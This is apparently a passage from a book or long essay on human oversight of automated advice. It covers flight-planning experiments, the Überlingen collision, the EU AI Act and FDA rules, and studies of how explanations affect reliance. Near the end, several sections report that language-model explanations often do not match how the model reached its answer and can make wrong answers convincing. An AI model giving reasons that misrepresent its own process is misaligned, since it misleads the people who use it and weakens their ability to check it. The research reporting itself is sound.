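In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) ran such a test with 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The pilots had to change an aircraft's route after take-off because of bad weather, using a program that displayed maps, forecasts and the fuel and time each route would take.

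The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions. In the first, pilots sketched their own routes by clicking on navigation points, and the computer worked out the consequences. The second version also let them set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The third had all these tools, but the computer suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. All the pilots had the same weather data and worked through the same four cases in the same order.

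On the first flight, from Portland to the Chicago area, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way. All 30 pilots went north of it. Eighteen of the 20 who could get a route from the computer flew the one it suggested, which passed close to the storm. Only two of the ten who had to sketch their own route chose that one, and six stayed further north. All these routes were reasonable, so no pilot had made a mistake, but the computer's design had changed what the pilots thought about.

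The pilots' spoken comments suggest that those who sketched noticed the risk because they had to build the route one leg at a time. At one navigation point, they zoomed in to decide whether to turn towards the destination or stay north for longer. They then saw how close the shorter leg came to the storm and wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. The other pilots saw a finished route on a map of the whole country. It seemed to clear the weather, so most of them never looked closely at that turn.

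On the second flight, pilots who planned alone chose the worse route more often. The storm looked smaller to the south, but there were headwinds that way, and four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes flew into them. Their routes took about eight minutes longer than the northern one and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in the sketching group had not looked at the wind map. In the two groups with computer-generated routes, 19 of the 20 pilots went north.

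Layton and colleagues designed the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, so that the computer would give bad advice. The program treated the forecast as certain. When told to avoid all turbulence and rain, it found an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms, which could have grown and merged. A western route was safer but had some turbulence. The computer would suggest the western route if a pilot accepted light turbulence and rain, but the automatic version suggested the eastern one first.

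| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Computer route on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The pilots who got an automatic suggestion made more bad choices than the other groups, but they did not accept the suggestion blindly. Nine of them worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups. Several planned a western route, saw moderate turbulence on its last third and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the computer's route because they had no other, and showed no sign of considering how uncertain the weather around it was. Layton and colleagues called "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. The word correctly describes the result, but a manager who took it to mean laziness would tell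 these pilots to consider alternatives, which they had already done.

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the result well either. One pilot who accepted the automatic suggestion said afterwards that he would prefer the western route. So did the pilot who had sketched an eastern route without any suggestion. The second pilot had chosen each leg by looking only at the next few navigation points, and never compared the two directions overall. The researchers found no apparent link between pilots' performance and their flying experience, though a sample of 30 could easily be too small to reveal a moderate one.

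These results are weaker evidence about errors than they appear. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an earlier report on the same pilots by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design caused four times as many of them to accept a poor route, but the difference was four pilots instead of one. If the sketching and automatic versions were equally risky, a split at least that uneven would occur about 30% of the time. The first flight gives much firmer evidence that design affects choices, because 18 of the 20 pilots in two groups took the computer's route, compared with 2 of 10 in the other group.

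The choice of route also depended on the pilot. Six of the ten pilots with the automatic version turned down the bad route, though they saw the same suggestion as the four who flew it. On the fourth flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, a route north of a storm was slightly quicker, but the storm was drifting north. A third of the pilots, including some in every group, went south to be safe. Layton and colleagues could not say which choice was right, and recommended that pilots always be able to build their own plan.

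*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) added 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Brittleness is a program's tendency to fail in situations that its designers did not foresee or chose to leave out. The program in this study failed when a forecast was uncertain. Designers usually guard against brittleness by giving a person the final decision. But a recommendation that arrives early in the person's own evaluation can affect how they assess the situation and compare the options, and a poor one can strongly push them towards a poor decision. This makes the person a weaker safeguard than the designer assumed.

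### An incomplete list

A similar test with military planners produced a milder result. In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder describe a program that lists the ways an enemy might arrange its forces. Eighteen members of the US armed forces each worked through three scenarios with it. In one scenario, the list left out every arrangement in which the enemy defended all the approaches.

Two evaluators scored the planners' lists, and average quality in that scenario was no lower with the program's help than without it. But some planners copied the gap. The paper gives their number as three in one place and five in another. Only one planner left out the same arrangements when working by hand. On the larger count, the gap misled three of the study's five experts, meaning people with at least six years' military experience, and two of the 13 less experienced planners.

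Those numbers are too small to show that expertise makes people more vulnerable. But they do suggest that choosing experienced supervisors would not be a complete remedy, particularly since the experts had done significantly better than the others when working without the program. Four of the five planners who copied the gap had even made their own lists before they saw the program's.

Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky answer like the flight planner's. That is plausible, because a human planner can add to a list without rejecting anything on it. But an omission gives her nothing to inspect, just as a mammogram without marks gave the radiologists no reason to look again.

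### Users who knew how the system reasoned

An experiment by Lehner and Zirk in 1987 gives a reason to doubt that a machine should solve problems the way its operator does. Bainbridge's earlier argument might suggest that it should, since it held that a person can monitor a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer uses methods the person can follow.

*User-Interaction with Self-Learning Systems* (Tolcott, Lehner and Mullin, 1989) describes an experiment in which a person and an expert system solved problems together. They had to cooperate because each lacked some of the data. The researchers varied whether the two used the same problem-solving procedure and what the person knew about the system. One group learned nothing about how the system worked. The other learned about inference networks, in which pieces of evidence support intermediate conclusions and these support a final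 one. That group also saw a diagram of such a network and a simple example of it in operation.

People who had this lesson performed better whether or not the system's procedure matched their own. Among them, those whose procedure differed from the system's did better than those whose procedure was the same, probably because different procedures lead to different mistakes. A person who follows the same procedure as the machine will tend to repeat its errors when she checks its work. A different procedure makes her check more independent, but she can benefit from this only if she understands what the machine's conclusion is based on.

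This result can support either side. The lesson was a form of training, and it improved performance without any change to the system's procedure. But the participants had struggled because nobody had told them how the system worked, which is hardly a personal failing. A maker could supply the same diagram with the product.

The participants had also learned a fairly simple task in a brief session and lacked an expert's years of habit. Tolcott and colleagues therefore tried a similar idea with eight US Air Force targeting specialists. Each received a ranked list of airbases to attack from a simulated expert system and had to work out why it ranked them that way. Half also received a one-page summary of the system's seven steps. After the researchers dropped one misleading item, those with the summary had correctly judged 77% of the factors that might have affected the ranking, compared with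 63% for the others.

According to the report's abstract, the specialists with the summary performed better. The difference was not statistically significant, and because individual scores ranged from 17 to 32 out of 34, one or two people could have produced it. The experiment measured whether people could explain advice, but someone who can explain a recommendation may still misjudge it.

After the scoring, the researchers also found a flaw in their own system. It always gave a high value to attacking unsheltered aircraft at bases with only one or two, which no reasonable planner would do. A specialist who answered sensibly would have lost marks for disagreeing with the machine, so the researchers analysed the results with and without those aircraft. They reported that users typically worked out their own solutions, often by different criteria from the system's, and then questioned the system's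 answer. An employer who counted only rejected recommendations might have seen this questioning as resistance to the technology.

### The collision at Überlingen

In all these studies, the operator had one adviser. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airline crew received opposite advice from two. Their Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging near Überlingen in southern Germany at about 36,000 feet. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their units exchange signals so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

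An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, its TCAS advised a climb. The co-pilot pointed this out, and another pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction. Meanwhile, the Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS, which had advised a descent. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

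This looks like a clear case of underreliance, because the machine's advice was correct and the crew rejected it. In its 2004 report, the German accident investigation bureau (BFU) listed two immediate causes. The Tupolev crew followed the controller's instruction to descend and kept descending after TCAS advised them to climb. The controller had not noticed the conflict in time, and when he told the crew to descend, he could no longer ensure the required distance between the aircraft.

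The BFU also found organisational causes. Regulators and airlines had not integrated TCAS properly into the rest of aviation. The rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), national authorities, airlines and the system's manufacturer differed, were incomplete and partly contradicted each other. The Tupolev's operations manual described following the controller's instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision and treated TCAS as an additional aid. The crew had studied TCAS but had not practised with it in a simulator. In Zurich, the air navigation company had for years tolerated one controller working at night while the other rested.

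The design of the system also kept information from the people who needed it. TCAS gave its advice only in the cockpits, so the controller did not know that he was contradicting it. The crew could not see the whole situation, and the controller misinformed them about where the other aircraft was. With a good understanding of TCAS, however, they could have worked out from its instruction to climb that the other crew had probably been told to descend, because the two units choose opposite manoeuvres. A pilot who had practised with TCAS might have remembered this in time, but one who thought of it as a backup to the controller had much less reason to.

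So a better-trained crew might well have survived, but blaming the crew alone would have left the next crew with the same contradictory rules. In 2003 ICAO changed the rules to make clear that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite. In Woods's terms, that removed the double bind, because pilots who followed TCAS no longer had to defend disobeying the controller. The rule suits a decision made in seconds, when each crew's safety depends on the other crew following its own system. A similar rule would work badly for diagnosis, because a doctor usually has time to look for evidence that the machine lacks.

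### How the law divides the burden

European law places duties on both the makers of AI systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names.

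Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. This addresses both positions, since competence and training concern the person, and Woods thought operators lacked authority. But an employer can formally grant authority and still punish every mistaken override. Knowing about automation bias also gives people little protection. Manzey and colleagues warned all 42 students that their aid was imperfect, and 18 still followed its wrong diagnosis.

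The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

An American statute from 2016 exempts some programs that advise clinicians from regulation as medical devices. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the program. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that makers describe the program's logic, the data behind it and the results of clinical testing in plain language. The exemption does not cover programs that analyse medical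 images, so the mammography tools remain medical devices. It also does not suit advice for emergencies, when a clinician has no time for such a review.

The FDA's test is close to a test of whether advice lies outside the clinician's mental model of the task. But it concerns what a clinician *could* review, and people who can review the evidence may not do so, or may not take it in. Five of Manzey's students opened every gauge they needed and still approved a wrong diagnosis. The revised guidance also loosens the restriction on the take-it-or-leave-it format that worried Woods. Under the 2022 version, programs that give a single recommendation generally did not qualify for the exemption. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

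Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects to relying on human oversight. He compared 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people behave in that role, and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. The policies then do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to use. They also let the algorithm's makers and buyers shift the blame for its mistakes to the person overseeing it, who had little chance of catching them.

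Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. It could go ahead only after the public had a chance to review the plan. Lehner and colleagues had similarly argued that we should assume a supervisor cannot tell good advice from bad until shown otherwise.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and argues that they therefore need better institutions around them. Democracies have long put checks on the fallible people they give power to, and he proposes similar principles for the oversight of AI, such as requiring overseers to justify their decisions and limiting how long they serve. There is also evidence that people can sometimes catch bad advice.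 The workers who screened reports of child abuse corrected many scores that were too low, and participants in the aircraft-conflict task rejected 73% of the wrong advice. But both groups had their own information to judge the advice by, and a law cannot provide that information just by appointing an overseer.

Green's demand is also easier to meet than it may sound. A hospital that wants to buy a mammography tool could ask some of its radiologists to read the same scans with and without it, including scans of cancers the tool is known to miss, as Yan Chen's team did. If the radiologists miss more of those cancers with the tool than without it, the hospital will know before any patient is at risk that naming a radiologist as the overseer is not enough.

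## Explanations that give the machine's reasons

In most experiments, explanations have made people more likely to accept a machine's advice, whether right or wrong, and have done little to help them tell good advice from bad. In principle, explanations could reduce both underreliance and overreliance, because a doctor who can see why a program suggests lupus should be able to accept the suggestion when the reasons are good and reject it when they are bad. For the same reason, a hospital that finds its radiologists miss more cancers with a tool than without it might ask the maker to add explanations.

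### What the operator sees

The simplest addition to a machine's advice is a confidence figure, such as "73% pneumonia". A program that sorts cases into categories usually computes a number for each category and rescales these numbers to add up to one. Engineers can then adjust the figures using cases with known answers, so that about 80% of the answers marked "80%" are right. The operator can see from a low figure that the machine may be wrong, but not why, and she gets no warning of mistakes the machine makes with high confidence.

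Feature weights show how much each input contributed to the result. Suppose a program estimates the chance of pneumonia from three inputs:

score = −3 + (1 × fever) + (0.5 × shadow) + (3 × age)

Fever is the patient's temperature in degrees above 37 °C. Shadow is a rating of the chest X-ray from 0 (clear) to 4. Age is 1 for patients of 80 or over and 0 for everyone else. The program turns the score into a probability:

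probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

An 84-year-old man has a temperature of 37.5 °C and a shadow rating of 1. A 60-year-old woman has a temperature of 39 °C and a shadow rating of 4.

| | Start | Fever | Shadow | Age | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 84 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 73% |
| Woman, 60 | −3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 73% |

Both patients have the same confidence figure but different weights. Three of the man's four points come from his age. Without them, his score would be −2 and his probability 12%, so a doctor who thinks age should count for much less has good reason to doubt the result.

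The woman's points come from her fever and her X-ray, as they should. But heart failure can also cloud an X-ray, and her fever might have another cause. If so, the program is wrong about her, and its explanation looks as sensible as it would if she had pneumonia. Suppose she also has swollen ankles, a common sign of heart failure. The doctor can see that the program didn't use the swelling. That kind of knowledge helped Balakrishnan's forecasters, but the weights don't show how much the swelling matters.

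A neural network has no short formula like this one. A common method, LIME, changes or removes parts of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results for that one case. The screen can then highlight the words that counted most. For images, a heat map colours the regions that most influenced the output. These explanations are approximations, so they can misdescribe how a program reached its answer, even when the answer is correct.

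Another approach is to show the operator similar past cases. A program that names the bird in a photograph might also display the three most similar photographs from its training data. If they show a different species, the operator has reason to doubt the name. If they all show the named species, she learns that the bird resembles that species, but the bird may resemble another just as much.

A language model can also write out its reasons in sentences. These can give the operator more to examine than any of the other explanations, including facts she can look up and arguments she can follow, but they can also make a wrong answer convincing.

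### More acceptance, whether or not the advice is right

By 2020, several experiments seemed to show that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the machine in these experiments was much better at the task than the people. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the machine's help, while the machine alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people accept more of the machine's advice would have raised their score, and accepting all of it would have raised their score to 87%.

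Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the machine did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer law-school admission questions. About 100 people completed each version of each task, and they learned the right answer after every decision. Some saw the machine's advice with a confidence figure, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of highlighted words. For the admission questions, the researchers wrote a short argument for the machine's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

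On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the machine scored 84%. People given the machine's advice and a confidence figure scored 89%, and adding highlights to explain the machine's answer gave 88%. In all three tasks, no explanation raised scores significantly above those achieved with advice and the confidence figure. For the beer reviews and admission questions, explaining the machine's answer raised scores when that answer was right and lowered them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

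The book reviews were an exception. When the machine was wrong about a book review, people did about 5% better with highlights than with the confidence figure alone. Most of the machine's mistakes on the reviews were easy to spot, so people may have learned to be wary of it.

Explanations added so little partly because the confidence figure was already useful. In each set of 50 reviews, the half with lower confidence contained seven of the machine's eight mistakes. But the machine was right in the other 18 of those 25 cases, so a low figure was only a hint that it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues highlighted the evidence for both answers whenever confidence was low. People then followed the machine less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve.

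Confidence figures also did well in *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), a smaller experiment on meal planning for people with diabetes. Before seeing any explanation, the 108 participants could hardly tell good advice from bad. They abandoned 46% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong (94 of 203) and corrected only 42% of their wrong answers when it was right (200 of 481). Accuracy then rose significantly among the 18 participants who were shown the AI's confidence alongside their own, but that group is too small to establish how large the benefit is.

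### A case in which highlights helped

Explanations did somewhat better in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, which introduced the two rates of reliance described earlier. The researchers analysed answers from 199 participants, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were fake or genuine, before and after seeing the machine's advice. The advice was right for eight reviews and wrong for eight. Half of the participants also saw coloured highlights showing which words pointed towards a fake review and which towards a genuine one.

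| | Switched to correct advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 28.1% |
| Advice with highlights | 38.9% | 30.5% |

Highlights made people more willing to accept correct advice, and the small rise in acceptance of incorrect advice was not significant. The difference between the two acceptance rates grew from 1.5 to 8.4 percentage points, which suggests that people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and were not just readier to accept any advice. The evidence is thin, because the increase for correct advice was only just significant (p = 0.05). Final accuracy was also low, at 56% with highlights and 54% without.

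Schemmer and colleagues suggest that the highlights may have taught people something about the task. Most people have little idea what distinguishes a fake review and do barely better than chance at spotting one. Highlights might draw their attention to a pattern they can learn to recognise for themselves. A radiologist with 20 years' experience has less to learn from a coloured patch on a scan.

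Earlier results were just as mixed. Schemmer and colleagues list five studies that tested feature weights. The weights made reliance more appropriate in two studies and less appropriate in two, and had no effect in one.

### Heat maps and a biased program

Heat maps helped little in the study of 457 clinicians mentioned earlier. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked the clinicians to assess whether patients' acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Each clinician assessed some cases alone, three with a reasonably accurate program, and three with a program that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased version gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays.

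The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. The accurate program raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased program lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. The heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of that loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped a little but clearly didn't undo it.

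Some heat maps showed evidence of the program's bias by highlighting low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To recognise this, a doctor had to notice that the coloured area was bone, realise that bone can reveal a patient's age, and conclude that the program was using age to diagnose pneumonia. In the three-input formula, the same bias appears as a 3 next to the word "age".

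A heat map also shows only which region influenced the result. If the colour covers a cloudy part of the lung, the program may have responded to signs of infection or to fluid from a failing heart, and the heat map would look the same in both cases.

Heat maps also added little to an ordinary program's advice in a study of 35 neurosurgeons, who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the program's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not significant. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts this study among the few with a low risk of bias.

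### When the explanation is wrong

Jabbour's heat maps accurately showed a program using bad evidence, but an explanation can also be wrong itself. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) tested how wrong explanations affect people's decisions. Its 136 participants each identified 12 birds from photographs, saw a program's answer with an explanation, and answered again. The program was right about six of the birds. For half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, the explanation did not fit the species the program had named.

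Some participants saw the three most similar photographs in the program's training data. When the photographs didn't fit, at least two showed some other species. The other participants saw a written description. When the description didn't fit, it contained a factual error, such as mentioning a grey head for a species that doesn't have one.

The researchers classed 83 participants as experts based on a short test. When these experts' first answer was right and the program's was wrong, they kept their own answer in 57% of cases if the photographs didn't fit the program's answer, but in only 29% if the three photographs all showed the bird the program had wrongly named. The written descriptions had no such effect.

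Photographs that didn't fit also made experts less likely to accept correct advice. In this experiment a bad fit didn't help experts identify wrong advice, because the researchers had made bad fits equally common with right and wrong answers. In ordinary use it might help a good deal. Suppose a program is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its photographs fail to fit 10% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. An operator would see 18 bad fits, 8 with right answers and 10 with wrong ones. The program would be wrong in 56% of the cases with a bad fit, compared with 20% of all cases. A maker could measure these rates before selling the program, and a buyer could ask for them.

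### An explanation as a sign of competence

People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the machine is competent, and then follow its advice without examining the reasons. Buçinca and colleagues proposed this account, and *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) draws on it. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, the explanation raises the operator's trust in the adviser, which makes her more willing to accept everything it recommends.

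The clearest evidence comes from an experiment, cited by Jakubik and colleagues, in which people followed a machine significantly more often when it gave feature weights or examples, even if the content was random. No one could have learned anything about a particular case from random content, so the mere presence of an explanation must have caused the increase. Psychologists have found something similar with explanations between people. According to Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people often find an explanation compelling even when it contains little content, or content that experts consider irrelevant. Superficial features matter more when people have little time or knowledge.

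Jakubik and colleagues tested an explanation that looks informative but can never contradict the advice. In their pilot study, 121 people decided whether to approve loans with a program's advice. Some also saw the profit or loss the program predicted from lending and from not lending. The program always recommended the option with the higher predicted return, so a mistaken prediction led to mistaken advice and was then shown as support for it. People who saw these figures followed the advice more often, especially when it was wrong. These preliminary results suggest that showing the predicted returns in dollars made the advice more persuasive without adding independent evidence.

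A comparison group in the same study saw a list of how important each input was to the program overall. The list was the same for every loan, so it couldn't help anyone decide which recommendations to reject.

The account doesn't explain everything. In the hotel-review experiment, people took more of the machine's correct advice when it came with highlights, but they rated their trust in the machine almost the same with highlights (4.40 out of 7) as without (4.45). The bird experts paid attention to content, since the photographs that didn't fit changed their decisions. People seem to examine an explanation when they can easily compare it with something they know. A bird expert immediately sees that three photographs show different birds, but few clinicians would ask why a program had coloured a rib.

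### Fluent reasons

It is reasonable to treat a good explanation from a person as evidence. Suppose a specialist is right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. She can explain 90% of her right answers convincingly but only 30% of her wrong ones, because she tends to notice the gaps as she talks. After a convincing explanation, the odds that she is right are

4 × 0.90 / 0.30 = 12 to 1

or 92%. Now suppose a language model is also right 80% of the time but produces convincing reasons for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The odds after a convincing explanation are

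4 × 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 4.2 to 1

or 81%. Someone who treats the model like the specialist will be 92% sure when she should be 81% sure. In this invented example, the model's skill at explaining is what makes its explanations poor evidence.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge a model's answers from its explanations. For multiple-choice questions, they took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the letters A, B, C and D. For short answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability of "true". Without seeing these numbers, participants read the answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

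The researchers then compared every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and calculated how often the right answer had the higher confidence rating. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants' ratings scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' probabilities were therefore a fairly good guide to which answers to doubt, but little of that information reached the people who read the explanations.

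In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging whether it was right. People scored 0.54 on this judgment with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that isn't meaningful. In one set of questions, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the bare sentence about nine.

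People were less confident when the explanation began with an expression of doubt, such as "I am not sure", although the researchers had chosen these openings without regard to the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. People were better at judging these answers, but their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, so recognising a doubtful one didn't help them much.

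The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and the researchers chose many questions that were hard for the models. The exact scores are therefore a poor guide to how the models of 2026 would perform.

### Reasons, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues separated the effects of explanations from those of sources. Their 308 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from an imaginary language model called Theta, which was right half the time. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. The first two columns of figures below are their results. The other two are calculations of how many answers people would get right if they agreed with Theta at the same rates and Theta were right 50% or 95% of the time.

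| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Score if Theta is 50% accurate | Score if Theta is 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 64.9% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 75.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 71.3% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 77.1% |

Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Participants also rated the justification for wrong answers as highly as that for right ones, at 5.5 out of 7. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, so they were the only addition that reduced overreliance when used alone. (Without either, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

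The best design depends on how often Theta is right. When it is right half the time, sources alone give the highest score. When it is right 95% of the time, sources with an explanation score higher, because people then lose far more by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones. Every score in the last column is well below the 95% that people would get by always agreeing with Theta.

Sources helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The links were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which Kim and colleagues note is not always true of sources from such systems.

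Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and none of the 12 for right answers did, so a contradiction was a strong sign that the answer was wrong. In one explanation, more than two-thirds of South America's population was said to live in Brazil, but the figures given were 213 million out of about 430 million, which is roughly half. Participants still agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83% when it was consistent, even though they needed only simple arithmetic to see the problem. A model that contradicts itself less often will give its readers fewer of these warnings.

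### Reasons that did not produce the answer

The explanations in these two experiments could not have described how the model reached its answer. Kim and colleagues told ChatGPT which answer to defend, so it wrote a case for "yes" and a case for "no" on the same question. Steyvers and colleagues got the multiple-choice answers, then asked for the reasons in a separate request.

Explaining why an answer is correct is different from explaining how a model arrived at it. Kim and colleagues cite several studies that found language models' explanations often don't match how the models reached their answers. They also note that people can easily manipulate a model into justifying false information. A reader can't tell from the text when an explanation doesn't match the model's process, and even developers find the mismatch extremely hard to measure.

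Many users assume that the reasons a machine gives match how it reached its answer. In interviews with 16 people who used ChatGPT, Kim and colleagues found that nine took its responses as at least partly a description of how it reached its answers, particularly when it cited sources or worked through a problem step by step. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this idea.

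Most of the 84-year-old man's pneumonia score came from his age. A language model that wrote up the result might mention only his slight fever and the faint shadow on his X-ray, which are good medical reasons. His doctor would then lose her only clue that the program was relying on something irrelevant. She could still ask whether these findings justify the diagnosis, and she ought to conclude that they don't. So a reason that had no part in producing an answer can still help someone check it, though it can't help her predict where the machine will fail next.

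Many models now display long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how people respond to displayed reasoning that contains errors. People's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the steps were flawed, and those who agreed more were less likely to detect the errors. Similarly, people in Pescetelli and Yeung's experiment came to trust advisers who agreed with them.

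### Experiments in 2026

The older pattern has mostly held up in recent work. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference. The effect on acceptance did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice, so there is no evidence here that explanations helped people distinguish the two.

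*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations from a language model increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Persuasive explanations also made people slower and their response times more variable, which would be a problem for a controller with only seconds to decide.

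*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found evidence to the contrary when it tested several kinds of help with law-school admission questions, the task on which Bansal's short arguments had failed.

| People saw the AI's answer with | Agreed with correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
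| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The probabilities made people more sceptical overall, so they corrected more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Explanations from a language model led people to correct many more wrong answers and reject far fewer right ones. The table implies that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people given these explanations outperformed the AI alone by about 12 percentage points. They still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

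This is the clearest improvement in discrimination among these experiments, and the task may explain it. An admission question contains all the facts a reader needs, so anyone who follows an explanation carefully can check each step against the text. Bansal's participants could do the same, but the explanations they read were at most two sentences long and gave reasons for the machine's answer even when it was wrong. A planner who reads a fluent argument for ordering four hundred units has no such text to check it against.

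## Explanations that let the person check the answer

A reader who can test each step of a machine's argument against an exam question has little need to decide how far to trust the machine. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations rarely help unless they let a person verify the answer. In their account, an explanation helps a person and a machine make better decisions together than either would alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer with less effort than solving the problem alone.

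### A maze and a loan

Suppose a person has to decide whether a maze has a route from entrance to exit, and a program's answer is yes. If the program gives only that answer, she can accept it or solve the maze herself, so her accuracy will be either the program's or her own. If the program also draws its route, she can check whether the line crosses a wall, and solve the maze herself only when it does.

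If the machine is right with probability a, she solves the remaining mazes with probability h, and her check never fails, then

joint accuracy = a + (1 − a)h

For the hundred cases described earlier, the formula gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, which matches the benchmark of 92. Even a poor adviser helps if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine a program that is right 10% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time, who together would be right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, or 82%, of the time.

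Computer science has many problems that are hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check. For example, it can take an enormous search to colour a large network of points with three colours so that no two connected points match. Anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

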